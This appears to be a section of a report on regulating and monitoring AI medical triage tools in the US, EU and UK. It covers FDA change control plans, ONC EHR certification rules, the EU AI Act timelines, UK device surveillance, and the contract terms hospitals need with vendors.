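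A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that the FDA's guidance on these plans calls for a justified reference standard and test data kept separate from development data.

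The FDA has no settled policy specific to generative AI. Its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, open for comment until October 2026, includes questions about monitoring after release but states that it is not guidance.

Companies that make certified EHR software must follow separate rules from ONC, the US health department's technology office (which has also used the name ASTP). Under ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the software must let users give feedback on evidence-based decision support and let the hospital export that feedback with the action taken, user, date and location. This requirement doesn't cover predictive tools, so a hospital can't assume that its EHR will export disagreements with an AI model.

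Until 28 December 2026, EHR companies must also manage the risks of the predictive tools they supply and support information about how those tools were built. A rule published in October removes both requirements from that date but keeps the one on feedback (The National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*). The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that many of the lost protections will depend on contracts and advises hospitals to review theirs.

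#### European Union

Lawmakers have postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. According to a European Parliament summary, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a safety component of products covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the European Commission may limit the AI Act's requirements where such laws already contain similar ones, to avoid duplication.

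#### United Kingdom

Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor medical devices in use and report serious incidents. Rules specific to AI are still proposals. The MHRA, the UK's device regulator, published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) in September, and the government has yet to respond to its recommendations. These include continuous monitoring in real use and stronger powers to protect patients, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules are sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026).

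#### What hospitals have to arrange themselves

Hospitals in all three places still have to decide how many cases to review, who sets the clinical criteria and when to withdraw a new version. To carry out these decisions, a hospital that buys its triage tool should make sure the contract gives it the full log of recommendations and decisions, notice before the vendor changes the model or prompt, time to run its frozen cases on the new version, and the right to stay on the old version if the new one fails.
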